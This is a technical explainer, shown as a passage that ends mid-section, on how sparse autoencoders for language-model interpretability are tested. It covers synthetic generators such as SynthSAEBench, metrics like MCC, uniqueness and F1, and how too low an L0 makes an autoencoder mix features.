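# Synthetic and real tasks for validating sparse autoencoders: what each can show, and why reviewers trust synthetic benchmarks less

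## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is it hard to tell whether one works?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, using only a few active units out of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept the larger network uses, such as Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. A person could then tell what the network is representing by looking at which units are on. SAEs have become a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

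Researchers keep proposing new versions of the sparse autoencoder, and to show that one beats another they need to score the units each finds. This is hard because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a real language model to compare those units against. One workaround is to generate artificial activations from concepts chosen in advance and check whether the autoencoder recovers them. Another is to use real language models and measure the quality of the units indirectly.

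### Features, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. If the list has 768 entries, each token becomes a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Each entry corresponds to a neuron, and a single neuron often has no clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

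Most work on SAEs therefore looks for directions instead, where each direction is a fixed mix of neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, every feature, meaning a concept the network actually contains, has its own direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) writes the activation as $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ holds the strength of each feature. The paper also assumes that there are many more features than dimensions, that the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and that only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero at any one time.

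A small example shows how a network can fit more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions spread out like the points of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If one feature fires at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction therefore gives about 0.31, even when the neighbour is inactive. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features fire at once.

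In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Larger spaces can hold more features per dimension with little overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Researchers have not settled how far real language models work this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list concepts that a single direction describes badly. They also note that a neuron with mixed meanings does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with one on-off neuron and four features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for A alone, and about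 0.7 if it fires for both A and B. The network therefore predicts better when the neuron responds to two features, even though the example involves no superposition.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, the encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list of latent strengths $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $a$:

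$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the constant offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Each remaining entry gives the strength of one latent (a unit of the SAE), and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives that latent's direction. Together, the columns form the learned dictionary, which can have far more columns than the space has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

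Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the SAE for using many latents, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. The third, which some versions leave out, helps latents that have stopped activating become active again. Such dead latents are common, and Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents died when they did nothing to prevent it.

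Two numbers usually summarise the outcome. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)},$$

so that 1 is perfect. For a dictionary of fixed size the two pull against each other, since fewer active latents normally mean a worse copy.

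The variants differ mainly in how they keep L0 low. The early SAEs used an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent strengths. Unlike a count of active latents, this sum has a gradient that training can follow. But the penalty also makes active latents weaker than they should be. If a single latent should fire at strength $c$, squared error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty is lowest at $c - \lambda/2$.

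TopK avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest latents for each activation and zeroing the others, which also fixes L0 in advance. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) tried the idea on image data, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), fixes the average number of latents across a batch of activations, so a simple token can use one latent and a complicated one more than 80. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes the latent when it falls below that threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains the thresholds with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient because L0 is a count and has no useful gradient of its own.

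Two further variants change the order in which the SAE uses its latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that contains smaller dictionaries inside the full one, like nesting dolls. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents, which pushes general concepts into the earlier latents and specific concepts into the later ones. The Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues picks its latents one at a time. It takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

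### The loss does not measure the goal

The loss does not measure whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the features of the network under study. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of the true structure as a separate endpoint that good reconstruction and sparsity do not guarantee.

Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which can fire at a time. It could have a latent for every point in the space and so reconstruct each activation perfectly. Its L0 and explained variance would both be 1, the best possible scores, but a researcher would learn nothing from it because its latents would just list every possible activation.

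Ordinary SAEs can go wrong in the same direction. Suppose a network has one feature for "red" and another for "triangle". An SAE that has learned both needs two active latents for a red triangle. If it learns a single "red triangle" latent instead, it needs only one and the reconstruction is just as good, so the sparsity term favors the wrong solution. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability" for reasons like this, and note that larger dictionaries make the problem worse because they have more room for such combinations.

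Identifiability is the question of whether enough data could determine which dictionary is right. Suppose that activations arise as $h = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, with a true dictionary $D^*$, true strengths $z^*$ and noise $\epsilon$. A method identifies the dictionary if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to harmless changes of order and scale. Classical results guarantee this when the true directions overlap little. When they overlap a lot, different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their latents. They advise treating the latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several, which seems the safest reading of that result.

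It is also not entirely clear what a correct answer would be. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the last but did not insist on it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

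In most of machine learning, researchers can check progress by measuring the loss on fresh data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but it did not track how interpretable the latents looked. They relied instead on reading latents by hand, checking how often latents fired, watching the reconstruction error, and running toy models whose true features they knew.

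### Three kinds of test

In a synthetic test, the researcher writes a generator that produces artificial activations from chosen features, then trains the SAE on those activations. The researcher knows every feature's true direction, which features fired in each sample and how strongly, and therefore the true L0, the average number of features active per sample. Anyone can then measure how far the SAE's latents are from the true features. The test doesn't show whether a real network's activations resemble the artificial ones.

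A natural-task test uses the activations of a real language model processing ordinary text. This is the setting people care about, but nobody knows the true features, how many there are, or how many fire on a given token. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which stand in for a direct measure of how well the latents match the features. Explained variance is one, and SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for language-model SAEs, includes several others.

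Semi-synthetic tests fall between these two. A real network learns its own representations, but the researcher chooses a task for which part of the right answer is known. A typical example is a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The rules determine what is on every square after each move, so a researcher can check whether some latent tracks a given square. But the researcher can't tell from the rules which directions the network uses to represent the board, or what else it represents.

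### Where synthetic testing came from

The practice is older than language models. SAEs descend from dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing that tries to learn a set of basic patterns from signals and write each signal as a sum of a few of them. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, introduced one of its best-known algorithms and demonstrated it on both synthetic signals and real images. Schnass took a theoretical approach in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, assuming that a known dictionary had generated the training signals and working out when the criterion behind K-SVD would recover it.

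*Toy Models of Superposition* introduced synthetic sparse data to the study of neural networks in September 2022. It studied the networks themselves and showed that small ones store features in superposition when the features are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". If real networks did store features this way, researchers would need a method for extracting them.

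Three months later Sharkey and colleagues (2022), then at the company Conjecture, published an interim report on just that. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, and made some fire more often than others and some fire together. They then trained a plain SAE, with an L1 penalty, on sums of the active features. To their slight surprise, it recovered the true directions over a range of penalties spanning almost a factor of ten, and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. An SAE with too small a penalty could reach a low reconstruction error while recovering the features poorly, which they could detect only because they knew the true features.

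On the synthetic data, they had also found three signs of a good SAE that could be checked without knowing the true features: the point at which latents begin to die, a flat stretch in the loss as the penalty rises, and close agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They then looked for these signs in a small six-layer language model, but the plots were too different from the synthetic ones to interpret. Dictionaries of different sizes often didn't match, and no latents died even in the largest one.

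The report did not establish why. The SAEs may have been too small or needed longer training, the real activations may have been noisier, or the model may have had no consistent true features to find. One of the researchers later wrote that he strongly suspected too little training. As a next step, the researchers suggested what was effectively a semi-synthetic test, using a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on a simple algorithmic task. They expected it to have fewer features and expected to have a better idea of how sparse those features would be.

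Two teams applied the method to language models the following year. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found their latents easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. Bricken and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a one-layer model, and described toy models with known features as crucial to their early progress. Researchers continued to start with synthetic data. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested their Matryoshka SAE first on a synthetic tree of features in 20 dimensions, then on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and finally on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote that nearly all work on new SAE designs included some synthetic experiment, but they thought most of these experiments were too small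 and too unlike one another to compare.

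## How is a synthetic test built, and what does it measure?

The result of a synthetic test depends on the design of the generator and the choice of scores for comparing the trained SAE with the true features. The simplest generators take a few lines of code. *Synthetic Data*, Decode Research's documentation for the toolkit behind SynthSAEBench, notes that small models train on an ordinary processor in under a minute.

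### The simple generator

The generator starts with the true dictionary. For each feature it draws one random number per dimension from a normal distribution, then divides the resulting vector $g_i$ by its length:

$$d_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}$$

This gives a direction of length 1 that is equally likely to point anywhere. The directions then stay fixed, and the generator repeats the remaining steps for every sample.

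It first decides which features fire. In the simplest version, feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$, independently of all the others. Each feature that fires gets a random strength $c_i$, and the rest get $c_i = 0$. The generator then adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths and adds a constant offset, or bias, $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

The vector $a$ is one artificial activation. Suppose there are two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and no bias. If the first fires at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). The SAE receives only those two numbers and must recover the directions from many such samples.

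The true L0 is the average number of active features. It equals the sum of the firing probabilities, so the researcher sets it by choosing those probabilities. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In one version, every feature fires with probability 0.00625, so the true L0 is 20. In the other, the probabilities range from about one in 316,000 to one in 16, and the true L0 is again about 20. Feature strengths are always positive and cluster around 1.

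In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) instead activated exactly $k$ features in each sample, with normally distributed strengths that could be negative. One of their tests had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE also uses exactly $k$ latents per sample, so this generator may favor that design.

### What SynthSAEBench adds

In language, concepts rarely occur independently. A text about golden retrievers, for example, is also about dogs. Some concepts are also far more common than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the sum above but made the concepts fire at uneven rates and in correlated, hierarchical patterns.

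The firing rates follow a Zipfian distribution, a power law in which a few features are common and most are rare. With the features numbered from most to least common,

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5,$$

rescaled to run from 0.4 for the first feature to 0.0005 for the last. The distribution matters because an SAE sees few examples of a rare feature, while common features dominate the reconstruction loss.

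To make features fire together, the generator draws one normally distributed number $u_i$ for every feature, with correlations between the numbers. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold:

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = \mathbf{1}[u_i > \tau_i], \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the threshold that a standard normal random number exceeds with probability $p_i$. For a feature that should fire 10% of the time, the threshold is 1.28. The thresholds fix how often each feature fires, so the correlation matrix $\Sigma$ changes only which features fire together. Two features that each fire 10% of the time fire together in 1% of samples if they are independent, and in 10% if their random numbers are perfectly correlated.

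With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, and storing a separate correlation for each would be slow. SynthSAEBench uses 25 random factors that all the features share:

$$u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}\,\epsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\;\eta_i$$

The shared factors are $\epsilon_k$, the weights $F_{ik}$ set how much each factor affects feature $i$, and $\eta_i$ is noise specific to that feature. The term $\delta_i = 1 - \sum_k F_{ik}^2$ keeps the variance of $u_i$ at 1. The generator draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, so the shared factors supply about a quarter of the variance of each $u_i$, and the correlation between any two of them is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative.

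The strengths come from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero:

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\,\epsilon'_i), \qquad \epsilon'_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The mean strength $\mu_i$ falls from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The spread $\sigma_i$ differs between features and is usually below 1, so when a feature fires, its strength is nearly always well above zero.

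Much stronger dependence comes from the hierarchy. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, and the other 5,504 features belong to no tree. A child can fire only when its parent does:

$$c_{\text{child}} \leftarrow c_{\text{child}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[c_{\text{parent}} > 0]$$

A feature at the bottom of a tree therefore never appears without the three above it. Siblings also exclude one another. For example, if "dog" and "bird" are both children of "animal", only one of them fires when the text describes one creature. If several siblings would fire, the generator keeps one at random and turns the others off. It then multiplies the child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's average strength, so "golden retriever" fires more strongly when "dog" does.

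These rules would make children rarer than intended, so the generator first raises their firing probabilities. It multiplies the probability of child $i$ by

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{p_{\text{parent}}}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over its siblings. Suppose a parent fires in 20% of samples and each of its four children should fire in 4%. Without any correction, a child would pass its own draw 4% of the time and find its parent active in a fifth of those cases, which gives 0.8% even before the siblings compete. The formula raises each draw from 4% to 32%. If the siblings' draws are independent, each child then fires in about 3.9% of samples, close to the target. The correction is only approximate, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that correlations between features can shift the actual rates.

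### The standard settings and the narrow dictionary

The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, fixes all these choices so that results from different papers are comparable.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
| Firing probabilities | 0.4 to 0.0005 |
| Trees | 128, with four children per parent and three levels below the root |
| Shared correlation factors | 25 |
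| Length of the bias | 0.5 |
| True L0 | 34 |
| Recommended size of the learned dictionary | 4,096 latents |
| Recommended training data | 200 million samples |

Some of the settings imitate real models. The activations have an average length of 28, which matches a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The generator draws the feature directions and then pushes them slightly apart, but the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour still averages about 0.15. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A model with more dimensions can hold many more features at the same overlap, because overlap grows very slowly with the number of features and shrinks as the number of dimensions rises.

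The recommended dictionary is deliberately too small, with one latent for every four true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect any SAE trained on a real language model to have fewer latents than the model has features, and they want the test to reproduce that shortage. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 active in an average sample, so an SAE that represented only those would leave about nine active features per sample out of its reconstruction. It can therefore lower its loss by mixing some of the missing features into its latents, but the latents then match any single feature less well.

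Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this mixing as the problem to solve, since SAEs on real models should face the same pressure. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* says the benchmark was meant to be difficult. But the shortage of latents also makes a low score harder to interpret, because the score could come from the SAE's design or from having too few latents. Korznikov and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by training 3,200 latents on 3,200 features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 16,000 latents for 1,000 features.

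### Scores for the learned directions

With the true directions $d_i$ known, the simplest score takes each feature and finds the latent whose direction $w_j$ is closest to it:

$$r_i = \max_j \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

Averaging $r_i$ over the features gives the mean nearest-latent similarity. Two features can have the same nearest latent, so a single latent can count twice.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to count only once. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs. For $L$ latents and $N$ features,

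$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(d_i, w_j)|,$$

where $M$ is any one-to-one pairing. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Because of the absolute value, a latent pointing exactly the wrong way counts as a perfect match. That makes sense when strengths can be negative, as in the generator of Song and colleagues, but less sense when features only ever fire positively.

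When the dictionaries differ in size, MCC leaves out the unmatched latents or features. Song and colleagues trained 160 latents on 80 features and got an MCC of 0.95, but the score counted only 80 of the latents. When they compared two such SAEs with each other, so that all 160 latents counted, MCC fell to 0.77. With 80 latents and 800 features, MCC was 0.75, although at least 720 features had no latent of their own. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an artificial SAE for SynthSAEBench-16k containing exactly the first 4,096 true directions. Its MCC is 1.0, even though it lacks three quarters of the features. This shows that a perfect score is possible at the recommended size, but not that training on the reconstruction loss could reach it.

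The number of dimensions also affects what counts as a good score. In two dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.64. In SynthSAEBench-16k, a random latent would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the nearest of the 16,384 features. An MCC of 0.75 is much better than chance in that benchmark, but a similar score in a very small toy model may be little better than chance.

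Uniqueness measures whether the latents cover different features. For each latent, it finds the most similar feature, then divides the number of different features found by the number of latents:

$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{|\{i^*(j) : j = 1, \dots, L\}|}{L}, \qquad i^*(j) = \arg\max_i |\cos(d_i, w_j)|$$

A uniqueness of 1 means that no two latents share a nearest feature, but the latents may still be far from those features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a uniqueness of 0.98 but an MCC of only 0.76 for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 25.

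### Scores for when latents fire

A latent can have the right direction and still fire at the wrong times. Chanin made an extreme example by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The MCC stays the same because the set of directions does, but each latent now fires for one feature and points along another.

To catch this, the researcher treats each latent as a detector for its most similar feature and compares its firings with the true ones. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature was really active. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are:

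$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature is active in 100 samples, and its latent fires in 150, including 90 of those 100. Precision is 90/150 = 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

F1 and MCC can rank SAEs differently. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the L0 of their BatchTopK SAEs from 20 to 25, MCC rose slightly, from 0.753 to 0.757, while F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73. With more latents active, a larger share of the firings were false positives, even though the directions were no worse. Chanin found across several designs that the two scores often peak at different values of L0, so a researcher tuning an SAE has to decide which score matters more.

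For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from the true labels. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached 0.88. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features better than the SAEs did.

Neither F1 nor MCC measures how strongly a latent fires. An SAE with an L1 penalty could underestimate every strength and still score perfectly on both. The researcher would notice the error only by looking at the reconstruction or comparing the strengths directly with the true values.

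### A worked example

The two true directions from earlier are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a hypothetical SAE has learned (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). All four have length 1, so their cosine similarities equal their dot products.

| Learned direction | Feature 1: (1, 0) | Feature 2: (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Latent 2: (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The latents and features can be paired in two ways to compute the MCC. Matching latent 1 with feature 1 and latent 2 with feature 2 gives an average of 0.80. The opposite pairing gives (0.96 + 0.00)/2 = 0.48. The MCC is the higher average, 0.80.

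The nearest-latent score matches each feature to its most similar latent. Latent 1 is the nearest to both features, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.96, so the score is their mean, 0.88. This is higher than the MCC because latent 1 counts twice and latent 2 does not count.

For uniqueness, each latent is instead matched to the feature it is most similar to. Both latents match feature 2, so they cover only one feature, and uniqueness is 1/2 = 0.5.

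The scores differ because latent 1 is a mixture of the two features, closer to feature 2. The nearest-latent score counts it as a match for both features. The MCC pairs it with feature 1 so that latent 2 can be paired with feature 2. Uniqueness counts latent 1 as a second copy of feature 2.

A synthetic test can also score how well each latent's firing matches a feature's. Suppose each feature fires independently in 10% of samples, always at strength 1, and each latent fires when the activation measured along its own direction exceeds 0.5. Latent 2 then fires exactly when feature 2 does, for an F1 of 1. Latent 1 fires when either feature is active, which happens in 19% of samples. As a detector of feature 2, it has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.53, so its F1 is 0.69. The average F1 is a respectable 0.84, but it does not test whether the SAE can detect feature 1, because both latents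 count as detectors of feature 2.

### What a percentage of recovered features hides

Papers often report the percentage of true features that an SAE recovered. To get this figure, researchers choose a cut-off and count the features whose match is better than that. In the worked example, the answer can be anything from 0% to 100%:

| Cut-off | Recovered, by nearest latent | Recovered, by one-to-one pairing |
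|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 0% | 0% |

In published results too, the percentage of features recovered can make a nearly random dictionary and a moderately good one look the same. Tang and colleagues used a strict cut-off of 0.95 and also reported the mean similarity of the best matches. On their synthetic data, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features with a mean similarity of 0.98. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, recovered only 24% with a mean of 0.84. An L1 SAE recovered 0% with a mean of 0.21, barely better than the 0.15 or so expected from 16,000 random directions. They also tested a Matryoshka SAE on activations from an image model, using the average activation for each type of image in place of the true features. It also recovered 0%, but with a mean of 0.68.

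Studies also differ in how they match latents to features. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered if any latent's decoder direction has a similarity above 0.8 with it, so one latent can recover several features. Tang and colleagues also allow this, but they compare the encoder's directions, which can differ from the decoder's. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that published recovery figures do not measure a common rate, because the generators, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

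A percentage also counts rare and common features equally, although SAEs learn common ones far more readily. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups of unequal frequency and trained 80 latents on them. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that appeared twice as often got about 2.6 times as many. In the uneven version of Korznikov and colleagues' test, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. If these were exactly the most common 7–9%, they would account for 50–59% of all feature firings.

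## What does full control over the true features and their sparsity reveal?

Researchers who generate their own data can compare an SAE's features with the true ones, and they can change one property of the data while holding the rest fixed. This control has exposed faults that would go unnoticed, or even look like improvements, in measurements on a real language model. The clearest example involves the choice of L0.

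### When an SAE may use too few latents

Papers on new SAE designs usually treat L0 as a free choice. Researchers train SAEs at a range of L0 values and favor the design that reconstructs activations best at each value. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a toy model to test whether this practice is safe.

Their generator has 50 features in 100 dimensions, all orthogonal, so there is no superposition. Some features fire more often than others, their firings are randomly correlated, and their strengths cluster around 1. The true L0 is 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million samples with L0 set to 5, 11 or 18.

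At 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent mixed correlated features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

To check whether the wrong latents came from a failure of training, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the loss for those latents with the loss for the correct ones. They limited the correct SAE to an L0 of 5 and measured its squared error on 100,000 samples. Its error was 4.88, while the SAE trained at an L0 of 5, with its wrong latents, had an error of 2.73.

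The higher figure is the correct SAE's error. Because the features are at right angles, this error is the sum of the squared strengths of the features the SAE leaves out. It leaves out about six per sample, and since those are the weakest, each adds about 0.8 to the error rather than 1. A mixed latent gives a lower error because it recovers part of several features at once.

Training therefore minimized the loss as intended, but the loss favored the wrong latents. The gap was even larger at an L0 of 1 or 2, where the wrong latents explained more than twice as much variance as the correct ones. So when L0 is below its true value, a researcher who picks the SAE with the best reconstruction may be picking the one with the worst latents. On a real model, the researcher would have no way to notice this because there would be no correct SAE to compare it with.

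### A two-feature example

An example with two features shows why an SAE can benefit from mixing them. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each fires at strength 1. Both fire in 40% of samples, only the first fires in 20%, and neither fires in the remaining 40%. The SAE can use only one latent per sample, and latent activations cannot be negative.

An SAE with the correct latents reconstructs the first feature perfectly when it fires alone. When both features fire, it can reconstruct only one and misses the other completely. If the latent for the first feature is replaced with an even mixture of the two, (0.71, 0.71), the SAE reconstructs the pair perfectly. But when the first feature fires alone, the mixture's best reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), a squared error of 0.5.

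| Sample | Share of samples | Error, correct latents | Error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire: (1, 1) | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| First fires alone: (1, 0) | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither fires: (0, 0) | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The wrong latent cuts the loss by three quarters. The loss can reach zero if the SAE's other latent, which the mixture has made redundant, moves to (1, 0). The SAE then has one latent for the first feature alone, one for both features together, and none for the second feature.

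The average number of active features here is exactly 1, equal to the number of latents allowed. The problem arises because a TopK SAE applies this limit to every sample. A BatchTopK SAE could use two latents when both features fire and none when neither does, so in this example it could keep the correct latents without reconstructing the input less accurately.

Mixing doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If both features fire with probability $p_{12}$ and the first fires alone with probability $p_1$, the correct latents cost $p_{12}$ and the even mixture costs $p_1/2$. The even mixture wins whenever $p_{12}$ is more than half of $p_1$. A slight mixture wins far more often. Tilting the first latent to point along $(1, \epsilon)$ gives an average error of

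$$p_{12}\,\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{1+\epsilon^2} + p_1\,\frac{\epsilon^2}{1+\epsilon^2} \;\approx\; p_{12}(1 - 2\epsilon) \quad \text{for small } \epsilon.$$

A tilt of $\epsilon$ removes error in proportion to $\epsilon$ and adds error only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total. With the probabilities in the table and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.32.

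Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of features at right angles to each other. If a TopK SAE ever has to leave out an active feature, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so some tiny change to it would reduce the error.

Their proof assumes an SAE with no bias and suggests that SAEs should mix even uncorrelated features. In experiments with five features, the SAEs mixed in a positive amount of a positively correlated feature and a negative amount of a negatively correlated one, but did not mix uncorrelated features. This is probably because a bias can supply the average amount of whatever is missing, so mixing helps only when a latent tracks departures from that average. In practice, correlation seems to decide how much mixing occurs. Concepts in language are often correlated, so mixing remains a concern there.

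### Feature hedging

A few months earlier, *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had described the same effect in SAEs with too few latents in total. The paper called it hedging, because the SAE adds some of a missing feature to the latent for a correlated feature. The table above also applies to an SAE with a single latent, which has the same two options, 0.4 and 0.1.

They trained single-latent SAEs on two features at right angles and varied only how the features fired together:

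- When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one exactly. The bias picked up the other, with a strength equal to its firing probability of 0.2.
- When the second feature fired in a fifth of the samples containing the first, and never otherwise, the latent took on some of the second. That component was about a quarter as large as the component along the first. Minimizing the squared error as in the example above predicts a ratio of 0.24.
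- When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent took on a negative amount of the second.

A stronger sparsity penalty did not help in the last two cases, because the mixing does not make the latent fire more often. It did help when the features were only loosely correlated and the second sometimes fired alone. Giving the SAE a second latent also fixed the correlated cases. But when one feature strictly implies the other, a second latent leads to feature absorption, a different fault in which a more specific latent stops a more general one from firing.

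*Sparse but Wrong* treats a low L0 as another form of hedging, in which the SAE can't use enough latents at once rather than having too few. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only 25 latents on their 50 features, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features fire on average, but some mixing remained. The best L0 for a small dictionary is therefore lower than the true L0 of the data, and no choice of L0 fully makes up for missing latents.

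### Looking for the same faults in Gemma

A toy model can also show which symptoms go with a fault, and researchers can then look for those symptoms in a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasoned that if many latents all contain a bit of the same common feature, their directions will resemble one another. They measured this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the $h$ latents:

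$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the 50 features had only 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap.

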